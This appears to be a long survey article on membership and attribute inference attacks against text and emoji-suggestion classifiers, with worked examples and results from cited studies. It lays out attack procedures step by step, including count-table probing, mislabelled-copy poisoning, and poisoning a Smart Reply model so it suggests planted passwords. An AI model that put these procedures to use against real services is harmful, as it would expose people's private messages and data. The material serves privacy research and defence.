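The attacker can also estimate the target record's distance from the model's decision boundary. They start from an input that the model gets wrong and move it along the boundary towards the record, keeping it on the wrong side, until it can get no closer. A cruder version adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the model still gives the right answer.

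The table gives the accuracy of these attacks on undefended models, where random guessing would score 50%. The one-query guess is the test of Yeom and colleagues, which classifies an example as a member whenever the model's top answer is right.

| Data | One-query guess | Score-based attack | Best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
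| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The label-only attacks were never more than four percentage points behind the score-based attack, and on three of the six datasets they did better. On the two image datasets, though, the best attack combined altered copies with boundary distances, and a score-based attack that also used altered copies would probably have done as well.

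Repeated queries can reveal more than a single query. On a model trained on 2,500 small images, fewer than 100 queries per record were enough to beat the one-query guess by four points. Below 300 queries, the attack that added random noise worked best. Measuring the distance to the decision boundary properly took about 2,500 queries per record, or about $0.25 at one commercial service's prices, and performed as well as the best score-based attack. The combined attack took about 12,500 queries.

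Most of these models were badly overfitted. If a one-query guess is right 83.5% of the time, the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, and few companies would release a model like that. The experiments therefore show that labels can replace scores where score-based attacks already work, but they are weaker evidence that either attack would work on a well-trained emoji model.

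Text is also harder than an image to alter without changing its meaning. A photograph rotated by three degrees still shows the same thing, but removing two letters from "Juniper resigns on Friday" gives "Juniper signs on Friday". *Res-MIA* (2026) points out that label-only attacks depend on how easily the attacker can make meaningful variations. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), earlier label-only attacks on language models mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.56 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing), though they reached about 0.7 in one group of tests. An attack that used the model's probabilities scored between 0.58 and 0.83 in the same tests.

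An attacker could query an emoji model with versions of a message altered by synonyms, filler words or typing errors. In an invented example, the model might still suggest a rocket for 34 of 40 altered versions of "Great work on the Lima launch" if the message was in the training data, and for 27 of 40 if it was not. The attacker could use this difference, but would again need reference models to know what count to expect.

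### A spam filter that leaked through two labels

*Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond* (Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a spam filter that is similar to the emoji case. The filter returned only "spam" or "not spam", and the attacker wanted to know whether one user's emails had been in the training data.

The attack exploits the way the filter represents words. It has a word embedding, which assigns each word a point in space and places words that people use together close to each other. If Dana keeps writing about "Juniper" and "merger" in the same sentence, training on her emails pulls those two points together. The attacker cannot see the points, but can infer something about them from the labels:

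1. The attacker trains reference embeddings with and without the user's emails, and picks out the word pairs whose distance changes most.
2. The attacker takes 100 ordinary emails and adds one of the chosen words to the end of each, up to five times.
3. The attacker submits every version to the filter and notes whether the label changes, and after how many repeats. Two words that are close together in the embedding should change the labels in a similar way.
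4. An attack model, trained on the reference filters' labels, decides whether the user's emails were in the training data.

When the embedding and the filter were trained on different companies' emails, the attack was right 65% of the time with 10 sentences from the user and 79% of the time with 1,000. When both were trained on the same emails, the figures were 77% and 91%.

A model with only two possible answers can therefore reveal whose data went into it. But the test conditions favoured the attacker. In the harder version of the test, the embedding was trained on the emails of only 30 people. The attacker also had a copy of the target's emails, trained 500 reference embeddings and 500 reference filters, and submitted many queries. An emoji model built on a ready-made embedding that had never been trained on private messages would not leak in this way.

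Mahloujifar and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts the next word of an email, using only its top prediction, which is similar to seeing the one emoji a phone keyboard suggests. They looked for distinctive word pairs in a user's emails and typed each sentence through the first word of the pair. If the model completed even one pair correctly, they counted the user as a member. This was right 71% of the time on a model trained on 50 people's emails, and it needed no reference language models. When they didn't select distinctive pairs, the test labelled every user a member, because everybody writes some pairs that any model can predict.

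A rival might care less about whether the training data contains one particular sentence than about whether it mentions Project Juniper at all. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that label-only attacks on language models have mostly tested one text at a time, and extends them to whole entities. For an emoji model, this would mean trying many sentences about Juniper and looking for emoji that the other code names do not produce.

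### Getting by with one query

Sending thousands of queries per message is slow, and the company might notice. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number to one by doing most of the computation on the attacker's own computer. The attacker trains a set of substitute models on similar data that does not include the target record, then alters the record step by step until the substitutes no longer give the right answer with high confidence. A model that never trained on the record should get this altered copy wrong, while a model that did may still get it right. The attacker submits the copy to the target model once and classifies the record as a member of the training data if the model's answer is right.

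OSLO's main improvement is that it changes each record by its own amount. The older boundary attacks use one threshold for all records, so they mistake records that are naturally easy to classify for members. On an image classifier with 100 classes, OSLO found 18.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the older label-only attacks found at most 2.7%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures were 6.7% and 0.3%. Despite the high accuracies reported in 2021, the older attacks could rarely identify a member with confidence.

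Submitting several altered copies of the same record added almost nothing, because the result depended almost entirely on the most heavily altered copy. However, OSLO needs data from the same population as the target model's training set, which again gives a colleague an advantage over an outsider.

The attacker does not need to alter the Juniper message, because a model that never saw it would not suggest a duck for "Juniper signs on Friday". Alteration is useful for messages with ordinary reactions. Any model suggests a heart for "Thanks so much!", so the attacker has to distort the sentence until only a model that trained on it would still suggest a heart.

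### Comparing answers before and after an update

Companies retrain their models as new data comes in, and comparing two versions can reveal something that neither reveals alone. Averages are the simplest case. If a firm's average salary is $50,000 with 100 employees and rises to $50,200 after one more person joins, the newcomer earns 101 × 50,200 − 100 × 50,000 = $70,200.

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to trained models. The attacker runs a membership test on the old version and the new one, then combines the two scores. On a set of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 52% without the comparison to 79% with it. The gain was larger when the new data differed more from the old. In a workplace, a new project with its own vocabulary might have the same effect. With several updates, the attacker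 can also try to work out which one added the record, and so roughly when somebody wrote it.

This attack needs confidence scores. Jagielski and colleagues found that combining two yes-or-no membership verdicts made the attacker no stronger. Someone who sees only emoji can still save the suggestions for a fixed list of sentences and repeat the queries after each update. If the suggestion for "Juniper signs on Friday" changes from a handshake to a duck after an update, while the same sentence with other code names still gets a handshake, the new training data probably included something about Juniper.

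The count table is even easier to compare across updates, because the attacker can change it. Take the workspace from earlier, where colleagues have reacted to positive messages with 180 party poppers, 150 thumbs-up and 70 rockets. In this constructed example, the service updates its counts at once and includes reactions from every channel. It ranks tied emoji in a fixed order, in which the party popper comes first and custom emoji come last. A colleague who wants to know the counts can proceed as follows:

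1. The colleague opens an empty channel and posts cheerful messages, which the system labels positive.
2. The colleague reacts to these messages with a thumbs-up, one after another, and checks the suggestions each time.
3. After 30 reactions, both emoji stand at 180 and the party popper is still first. After the 31st, the thumbs-up moves into first place.
4. The colleague concludes that the party popper was ahead by exactly 30.

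This gives the gap between two counts but not the counts themselves. To find those, the colleague can add a new custom emoji to the workspace, because its count is certain to start at zero. If it replaces the rocket in third place after 71 reactions, the rocket's count was 70.

A single reaction can now change the top suggestion. The thumbs-up has 181 reactions and the party popper 180, so the next party popper given to a positive message creates a tie and moves the party popper back to the top. If this happens on a Sunday night when only the merger team is at work, the colleague sees the suggestion change and learns that someone on the team has just reacted to good news. The method can miss reactions, since another thumbs-up would not change the suggestion and would hide the next party popper. The colleague also learns none of the words in the message. But if private channels feed the counts,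 the colleague can detect a single reaction in a channel they cannot open.

A table updated once a week would mix that reaction with all the others from that week, and adding random noise to the counts would make the gap harder to detect.

### Does a larger set of emoji leak more?

Models with more possible answers leaked more in the early experiments. Shokri and colleagues sorted the same kind of purchase records into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes and trained a model on 10,000 records each time. They measured their attack's precision, the share of records it labelled "member" that really were members. Half the tested records were members, so random guessing has a precision of 50%. The last column gives the precision of the one-query guess, calculated from the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones.

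| Possible answers | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack | Precision of the one-query guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |

*Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020) repeated the experiment and found the same trend. The attack's accuracy rose from 49.5% for 2 classes to 76.0% for 100.

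Shokri and colleagues explain that a model with more classes has to retain more about its training data to tell them apart, and that it gives the attacker more confidence scores. With two classes, the scores always add up to 1, so the attacker gets only one independent number. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) adds the geometrical reason that more classes mean a smaller region for each.

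As the number of classes rose, though, accuracy on new records fell from 98% to 66%, so the models with more classes were also much more overfitted. They also had fewer examples per class, about 100 on average with 100 classes compared with 5,000 with two.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, separated these effects. They took image classifiers that had already learned from public pictures and trained them further on smaller datasets. The attacker's advantage at a fixed false positive rate followed a simple rule:

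advantage ∝ 1 / √(examples per class)

Quadrupling the number of examples per class halved the attacker's advantage. For the single most exposed record, halving it took about 13 times as many examples. Leakage increased with the number of classes, but this trend was less clear, and the number of classes has no effect in the theoretical model used to derive the rule. Models trained from scratch appeared to leak more than the rule predicts.

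If emoji models behave similarly, the number of emoji a model can choose from matters mainly because a large set leaves some emoji with very few examples. A model that chooses between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down may have millions of examples of each, so any one message hardly affects it. But the spam filter, which also had only two answers, still leaked information about people who had contributed many emails.

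The training data for a model with 2,600 emoji would include many messages with hearts and perhaps a few dozen with ducks. Average leakage could be low while the duck messages remained exposed. Shokri and colleagues tested no more than 100 classes, so any figure for 2,600 would be a guess. Rare emoji are also difficult for the attacker, who needs examples of them to train reference models. When Shokri and colleagues trained their reference models on artificial records, the attack's precision fell below 10% on a few classes that were rare in the target's training data.

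### What makes an attack feasible

The size of the output space matters less than the circumstances. An attack on an emoji model is most likely to work under these conditions:

- The attacker has a short list of candidate secrets. Twelve possible cities take twelve queries. Trying all 10,000 words of the keyboard's vocabulary takes 10,000 queries and produces far more false alarms.
- The text is distinctive. If only one company writes about Juniper signing anything, no other messages influence the model's answer to that sentence.
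- The training data repeats the secret. A dozen colleagues reacted to the Juniper message with a duck, which gives the message classifier twelve identical examples instead of one.
- Few people contributed to the model. One person's reactions can change the order of suggestions in a ten-person workspace, but would be very hard to detect in a keyboard model trained on a large number of phones.
- The service shows scores or a ranking. If training moves the duck from ninth place to second, an attacker who sees three suggestions will notice, and one who sees only the top emoji will not.
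- The model updates often. Two versions a day apart differ by one day's messages, so the attacker has fewer possible explanations for a changed answer.
- Queries are cheap. In a chat service, someone has to enter each sentence and open the menu, or write a program that does it, and the company can count the requests. The keyboard model runs on the attacker's own phone, where a million queries cost almost nothing and Google does not see them.

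## Inferring what a message said or who wrote it

Attribute inference turns a gap in what the attacker knows into a multiple-choice question, as Dana's colleague did with the name of a city:

1. The attacker writes down the known part of the message and the reaction it received.
2. The attacker lists plausible values for the unknown part.
3. The attacker fills the gap with each value in turn and submits each completed version to the model.
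4. The attacker ranks the values by how well the model's answers fit the known reaction.

### A worked example

In this constructed example, a colleague has seen a screenshot of a private message that reads "Priya starts ___ leave on Monday". Somebody has blacked out one word, but a teammate's heart reaction is still visible. The colleague can think of four kinds of leave. The colleague can also read the message classifier's confidence scores, and has a reference model trained on similar messages but not on this one.

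| Candidate | Share of all leave | Target model's score for the heart | Share × score | Reference model's score | Target ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parental | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| medical | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.072 | 0.12 | 3.0 |
| study | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| unpaid | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

The target model and a reference model that wasn't trained on Priya's message give the heart similar scores except for medical leave, where the target model's score is three times as high. Something in the target model's training data linked medical leave to a heart, and Priya's message is a good candidate. The colleague can't be certain, because another team's message about medical leave could have had the same effect. The target model's score for the heart is highest with the word "parental", and weighting the scores by how common each kind of leave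 is favors that word even more. But the reference model's score for "parental" is almost the same, since people everywhere react to parental leave with hearts, so the high score is little evidence of what Priya wrote.

The colleague learns less with label-only access. If the model suggests a heart for parental and medical leave and a thumbs-up for the other two, the colleague can rule out two of the four words but has to guess between the remaining two.

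An attacker may also try to infer a trait of the author. A model that relied on job titles, as in Slack's 2020 description, would take the title as an input, so an attacker who could set that input could try different titles. A classifier that takes only text has no separate input for the author's traits, so the attacker has to use words that hint at one, such as a team's slang. The emoji can also reveal a trait. Researchers have shown how to infer the skin tone someone chooses for their emoji from the noisy reports a phone sends.

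### How the method developed

Researchers worked out attribute inference on tables of personal data before anyone tried it on text. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues introduced it in 2014 with a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and extended it to other kinds of models in 2015. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, describe the 2015 version. The attacker tries each candidate value, notes the model's answer, and computes

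score = P(candidate) × P(model's answer | true answer)

P(candidate) is how common the value is in the population. The second factor comes from a table of the model's past mistakes. In Priya's case, it would be how often the classifier makes its current suggestion when the real reaction is a heart.

The first factor can easily hide the second. Mehnaz and colleagues ran the attack on models that predict how happy people are in their marriages, trained on 15,235 survey records. The attack tried to infer which respondents had watched an X-rated film in the past year, as about 20% had. Against a neural network, it identified six people as having watched one and was right about one of them. Its accuracy was still about 80%, because answering "no" for everyone is right about 80% of the time.

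Yeom and colleagues gave attribute inference a formal definition in 2017:

attribute advantage = P(right guess | record in the training data) − P(right guess | record not in the training data)

Suppose the colleague guesses the missing word correctly for 70% of messages in the training data and for 60% of similar messages outside it. The advantage is defined as the difference, 0.10, because the colleague could guess 60% correctly even if the model hadn't been trained on those messages.

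Yeom and colleagues found that this advantage depends on both overfitting and influence, which is how much the unknown value changes the model's output. If swapping "medical" for "study" never changes the scores, an attacker can't learn from them which word Priya's teammate wrote, however overfitted the model is. They also proved that an attacker can always turn an attribute advantage into a membership advantage, but they did not prove the reverse. Attribute inference may therefore be the harder attack.

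Mehnaz and colleagues dropped the population figures and looked only at which candidates lead the model to the known answer. Their confidence-based attack has three rules:

- If exactly one candidate produces the known answer, choose it.
- If several do, choose the one for which the model is most confident.
- If none does, choose the one for which the model is least confident in its wrong answer.

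The first rule needs no confidence scores, so they used it to build a label-only attack. The attacker collects the records to which the rule applies and treats the values it picks as correct. The attacker then trains a second model on these records to predict the unknown value from everything else, and uses its predictions for every target record, including those the first rule covers.

They tried both attacks on a decision tree that predicts how people like their steak, trained on 331 survey responses. The unknown attribute was age, divided into four groups. The 2015 attack put everyone in the most common group, which was right 28% of the time. The confidence-based attack was right 47% of the time and the label-only attack 40%. For the 75 people covered by the first rule, the label-only attack was right 96% of the time.

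The last figure is impressive, but a decision tree trained on 331 people can fit many of them individually, and the survey was too small to hold some people back for comparison. In the larger marriage survey, the first rule's picks were much less reliable. Among the people to whom it applied, the rule was right about 65% of the time for a decision tree and 56% for a neural network. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) has since introduced attacks aimed at the most exposed groups.

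### Recovering planted text from classifiers

Inferring a survey answer with four options is easier than inferring a word. To test whether classifiers reveal words from their training data, researchers add artificial records, called canaries, to the data and then try to recover them.

*Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (Elmahdy, Inan and Sim, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the emoji case. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 forums each post came from. They added a canary, a string of ten random words, to the rarest forum up to 100 times. An attacker who knew the forum and the first nine words tried each of the roughly 17,000 whole words in the model's vocabulary as the tenth, and ranked them by the probability the model gave to the right forum. The worked example uses the same method, with an emoji in place of the forum.

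The table shows how often the true word ranked among the attacker's best guesses. Each figure comes from ten runs, so a single run changes it by 10 percentage points.

| Copies of the canary | In the top 50 | In the top 100 | In the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 25 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Random guessing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

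The model wasn't badly overfitted, with an accuracy of 48% on training posts and 43% on new ones. But a successful attack only narrows a missing word down from 17,000 possibilities to 50 or more. When two words were missing, the attack succeeded in at most 30% of runs, even with 100 copies and 100 guesses, and it never recovered three missing words.

Elmahdy and colleagues also had to make the attack easier. At first, the model could identify the forum from the nine known words alone, so the tenth hardly changed the probability. They therefore added the same opening words once to each of the other 99 forums, with different endings, so that the model had to rely on the last word. Without this change, the true word ranked in the top 200 in only 10% of runs, a practical example of the influence condition of Yeom and colleagues.

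Workplace chat may naturally contain such contrasts. Many people write "I'm moving to the ___ office" with different cities and get different reactions, so the classifier can learn to use the city to predict the reaction. The dozen ducks on the Juniper message correspond roughly to the row with ten copies, where the attack mostly failed. But an attacker choosing between four kinds of leave has a much easier task than one choosing between 17,000 words. However, a dozen copies would influence the classifier far less in a training set of millions of messages than in one of 10,000.

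An attacker who has the model itself can recover longer secrets. In *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022) attacked classifiers that identify the purpose of a user's command, such as making a call. They planted sentences like "my pin code is" followed by four digits in the training data, and gave the attacker all of the model's parameters. Training adjusts the model to fit the text, but this attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the text to minimize the loss on the known label. Because words can't change gradually, each unknown word starts as a weighted mixture of all the candidates, and the procedure slowly shifts the weight onto one of them.

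In the best configuration, this recovered the whole PIN half the time, compared with one time in 10,000 by random guessing. After a single appearance in the training data, the success rate was 10% for the PIN and 33% for a sequence of four colour names chosen from twelve. These rates also come from about ten trials each.

Parikh and colleagues weren't sure why the attack worked. It did better on a larger dataset than on a smaller one, although memorisation, the obvious explanation, should have been easier on the smaller one. Ordinary precautions against overfitting brought its success rate close to zero. Of the three emoji systems, only the keyboard model is open to this kind of attack, because it is stored on the attacker's own phone.

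Neither experiment shows how exposed real messages are. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns against using the recovery of a canary to judge how vulnerable other training records are. It found that the result depended most on how the secret appears in the input, so a model that passes one canary test could fail another.

### When the attacker can add training data

So far the attacker has only queried the model. But anyone who uses a messaging service also writes messages and leaves reactions, which may end up in the training data. Adding training data to change a model's behaviour is called poisoning.

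In *Combing for Credentials*, Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of inference on a model for Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to a message. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from Reddit. The attacker could send messages and see three suggested replies, like any other user.

The experiment had three steps:

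1. The researchers planted 100 secrets of each type, such as passwords, in the replies. Each secret appeared in ten different replies.
2. The attacker added five pairs to the training data. In each, the message was a request such as "Give me all passwords" and the reply was a list of invented passwords. An attacker could do this by sending emails between two accounts of their own.
3. After training, the attacker sent 20 variations of the request and collected the suggested replies.

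The model had learned to answer the request with a list of passwords, some of which were the planted ones. The table shows how many secrets out of 100 the attacker recovered. Early stopping means ending training when the model stops improving on new text. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the model, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

| Secret | Ordinary training | Early stopping | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
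|---|---|---|---|
| Email names | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| Passwords | 37 | 22 | 0 |
| Email name and password together | 17 | 1 | 0 |

When each secret appeared only once, the attacker recovered none. When each appeared five times, the attack worked only with poisoning. The attacker also needed poisoning to obtain complete logins through the suggested replies.

An emoji model can't output passwords, and Jayaraman and colleagues note that even reply systems are safer if they choose from a fixed set of answers. But poisoning can also strengthen attacks that extract no text. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed this for membership inference in *Truth Serum* (2022). When they added eight mislabelled copies of each of 250 CIFAR-10 images to the training data, the share of members they detected at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 7% to 59%.

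Mislabelled copies help the attacker because they train the model to give the wrong label, so a correctly labelled original becomes an exception that the model has to learn separately. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would then label the image correctly whether or not the original was there. For one picture of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was above 99.9% with or without the original before any copies were added. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was in the training data, and at most 2.4% if it was not.

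In an emoji version of this attack, a rival might want to know whether someone has written "Juniper signs on Friday" and received a handshake emoji. The rival could post the sentence eight times in its own workspace, reacting with a cactus each time. If nobody else has written the sentence, the next version of the classifier should give the cactus nearly all the probability. If the handshake keeps a noticeable share, somebody probably has. The rival must use the same wrong emoji every time. When Tramèr and colleagues gave each copy a different wrong label, the attack did worse than with no poisoning.

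Ordinary messages are otherwise the hardest to detect, but poisoning puts them at risk. Among the 5% of images hardest to identify as members, adding four mislabelled copies of each raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also makes reference models nearly unnecessary, because it puts the confidence scores of different images on a similar scale, so one threshold works for all of them.

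Seeing only the predicted label can be enough for an attack if the model is simple. Tramèr and colleagues describe a perfect attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the most common label among the training records closest to it. The attacker adds copies of the target record so that the vote is nearly tied and the original, if it is in the training data, decides the result. In the count-table example, the colleague who made the thumbs-up and party popper counts equal did much the same. A single record rarely has such a clear effect on a neural network's output.

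It is unclear how many poisoned examples an attack on a real emoji model would need. The eight poisoned copies made up 0.03% of the training images, and the five pairs in the Smart Reply study made up 0.005% of the data. A classifier trained on hundreds of millions of messages might need many more copies, and the service's operator might notice them.

### Memorised, or true of people in general?

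An attacker who correctly guesses "parental leave" from a heart emoji may have learned nothing from Priya's message, because a model trained without it could lead to the same guess. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) argues that most published attribute inference works this way. In statistics, imputation means filling in missing data from known patterns, such as guessing someone's income from their job and age.

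A standard example of this distinction in the differential privacy literature is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer then raises the premium of a man it knows to smoke. The study has cost him money, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him, so he lost nothing by taking part. On this view, a privacy guarantee should protect him from the consequences of contributing his data, but it can't protect him from facts about smokers in general.

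One can separate the two cases by training models with and without the victim's record, as Feldman does to measure memorisation, and repeating the attack on each. If the attacker does just as well without the record, the information came from the population. Any drop in average success shows how much the record itself revealed. A company can run this test on its own model, but an outsider can only approximate it with reference models, as the colleague did with Priya's message.

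Jayaraman and Evans also compared each attack with one made without access to the model. They trained a neural network on 50,000 hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker knew everything in 10,000 of these records except whether the patient was Hispanic, and also had a sample of complete records from other patients. The task was to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic, when 28% were. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were right.

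| Size of the attacker's sample | Sample only | Sample and queries | Sample and the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 records | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 records | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 records | 24 | 33 | 50 |

With a large sample, access to the model made almost no difference. Queries without the sample did no better than picking patients at random. With a small sample, queries seemed to help a little, though most gains were within the margin of error. Only an attacker who could inspect the model's internals clearly benefited.

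Even that attack seems to have relied on general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients whom an attacker would misclassify using the sample alone but classify correctly using the model's internals, and found about 39. They removed these patients from the training data and trained the model again. About 23 were still exposed, although the new model had not been trained on their records. About 15 were no longer exposed, but 11 others had become exposed, so this may have been chance.

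Results from Mehnaz and colleagues also support the objection. They found that their attacks worked equally well on people whose records were not in the training data. In one test, they inferred whether people were married from a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. By their figures, the label-only attack classified 99% of the high earners as married and almost all the others as single. It was right about 70% of the time, but anyone who knows that high earners are more often married could do the same without the model. They compared their attacks with random guessing and with always naming the most common answer, neither of which uses links between attributes such as income and marriage.

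The objection does not apply to the planted text, because no pattern in the population links nine random words to a tenth. When Elmahdy and colleagues recovered the tenth word, the information must have come from the canary. The same is true of the PINs. In the Smart Reply study, a lucky guess could in principle match a common password, but guessing should also have turned up some of the passwords that appeared only once, and the attack found none of those.

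Attribute inference with poisoning can also beat an attacker who has no model. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by inferring people's gender from a model that predicts income. Without poisoning, the attack of Mehnaz and colleagues did worse than the attacker with no model. Tramèr and colleagues' improved attack did better once they added at least four mislabelled copies of each person's record, split between the two possible genders. With 16 copies, they identified 30% of the women, up from 1%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For Priya's message, the colleague would post all four versions of the sentence with a cactus on each, so that the heart on her real message stands out.

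For emoji models, the objection applies to most guesses based on common reactions, but not to those based on unusual ones. A model trained without Dana's message would be unlikely to suggest a fish for Lisbon unless other people had made the same joke.

People also disagree about whether learning a general pattern can violate someone's privacy. The computer scientist Frank McSherry has argued that it is simply science. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the patterns are public, because an attacker could then learn them without the model. Hospital records and private chats are different. An attacker with only 50 records of their own learned a good deal about patients from the model's internals, and a correct guess can harm a patient whether it comes from a memorised record or a general pattern. The distinction does affect how people can protect themselves. Someone worried about memorisation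 can keep their messages out of the training data, but this doesn't stop the model from learning a pattern from everyone else's.

### Inferences about a whole organisation

Sometimes the secret is a general pattern across many messages. A rival may only want to know whether morale at a company is low or whether its staff are discussing layoffs. Removing any one message would not hide this, and neither would differential privacy applied to single records. When Jayaraman and Evans trained their hospital model with ε = 1, the attack on its internals worked about as well as before. Among the emoji systems, the count table reveals the most about such patterns, because its suggestions directly reflect the habits of one workspace. If the first suggestion for bad news is a clown, any colleague can see how people at the company react to bad news. A message classifier blends the habits of many organisations,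 so an outsider can single one out only through words that nobody else uses, such as a code name. Preventing that would require a privacy guarantee that covers all of an organisation's messages together.

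## How well the attacks work, and on whom

There are no published attacks on emoji-suggestion models, so any estimate of success rates has to come from attacks on other classifiers. Most attacks on well-trained models do only slightly better than guessing on average. But a few people's records are much more exposed than average, and researchers disagree about how serious a threat this is.

### Text classifiers

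Sentiment classification is probably the task closest to suggesting emoji. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) trained two models to label texts from the standard SST-2 dataset as positive or negative: a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, and DistilBERT, a small neural language model. An attack that thresholds the loss, using one query per text, had an AUC of 0.56 against the simple model and 0.58 against DistilBERT.

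Even these figures may be too high. The members came from the dataset's training file and the non-members from its validation file, and the two files seem to differ in difficulty. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.05 on its training texts and 0.45 on the validation file, but only 0.23 on texts that the researchers had held back from the training file. More than half of the gap in loss between members and non-members therefore also appears between two sets of texts that the model had never seen. For the simple model, the share is almost three quarters.

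An attack on a model that reads hospital notes did much better. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, trained a classifier on 8,066 discharge summaries to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes. The summaries came from a research collection that leaves out names and other identifying details. The attack used all 50 of the model's probabilities and had an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47. Removing these details gave no protection, because an attacker with a copy of someone's note can remove them too before querying the model.

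These figures are a worst case. Sarkar and colleagues trained the attack on the target model's answers for notes whose membership they knew, which a real attacker couldn't normally do. Hospital notes are also much longer than chat messages, and the advantage fell to 0.39 when the researchers cut the maximum note length from 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,500.

The same study shows that processing text before training doesn't necessarily prevent membership inference, which bears on Slack's argument that its models receive only numbers derived from messages. Sarkar and colleagues extracted key phrases from 4,033 notes, had GPT-3.5 write new notes around them, and trained the classifier on the new notes alone. The attack still distinguished the original notes behind the training data from other notes, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.75 when the classifier was trained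 on the originals. However, Slack's similarity scores keep far less of a message than a rewritten note does.

In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) looked for the texts whose membership in the training data is easiest to infer. Safety classifiers flag harmful or distressed conversations with chatbots, and companies may need real conversations to train them. The attacker first trains a separate classifier on similar data and keeps only the borderline texts, those whose true label this classifier gives a low probability. If the target model is confident about one of these texts, it has probably memorised that text. The attacker checks this by comparing the target model's confidence with that of one reference model.

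Against a classifier that detects users in distress, the attack identified 19% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, about 3.5 times as many as the same comparison without the selection step. Against a classifier that recognises posts from a Reddit forum on depression, selection raised the AUC from 0.61–0.65 to 0.87. Including each training text two or four times raised the AUC for borderline texts to as much as 0.955, while for other texts it stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. The dozen duck emojis on the Juniper message would have a similar effect.

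Leakage was also higher for categories that depend on subjective judgement, such as controversial topics, than for more clearly defined ones, such as financial crime. Choosing an emoji is more subjective than either. When Hughes and colleagues compared the texts' embeddings, the borderline texts did not stand out from the rest. An ordinary sentence can leak if its label is unexpected, so a company could not find its most exposed messages just by searching for unusual content.

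All of these attacks test one text at a time. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models*, Shejwalkar, Inan and colleagues (2021) also tested whether a particular person's texts were in the training data, and found this significantly easier than testing a single text. According to Novak and Abusaqer, the results depended partly on how much text each person had contributed. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) describes similar attacks on models that generate text, some of them nearly perfect. The attacker needed only a few samples of a person's writing, which did not have to be from the training data. The most exposed people were outliers, people whose texts closely resembled one another, and people who had contributed a large share of the data. In a workplace, this might be someone who posts constantly in the same few phrases.

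### Medical models and the most exposed patients

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from medical models, most of which classify images. This evidence may still be a fair guide to text models, since Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Analyzing and Defending against Membership Inference Attacks in Natural Language Processing Classification* that text classifiers were in some cases more vulnerable to attack than image classifiers.

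Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, used seven datasets: two collections of chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms, and emergency department records. The smallest had about 16,500 images and the largest about 418,000 records. For each dataset, the researchers trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had trained on any given patient and about 100 had not. They then calculated a separate AUC for every record:

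AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds of the true answer among models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same figures for models not trained on it. This formula gave 0.92 for the Juniper message. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient's data was used.

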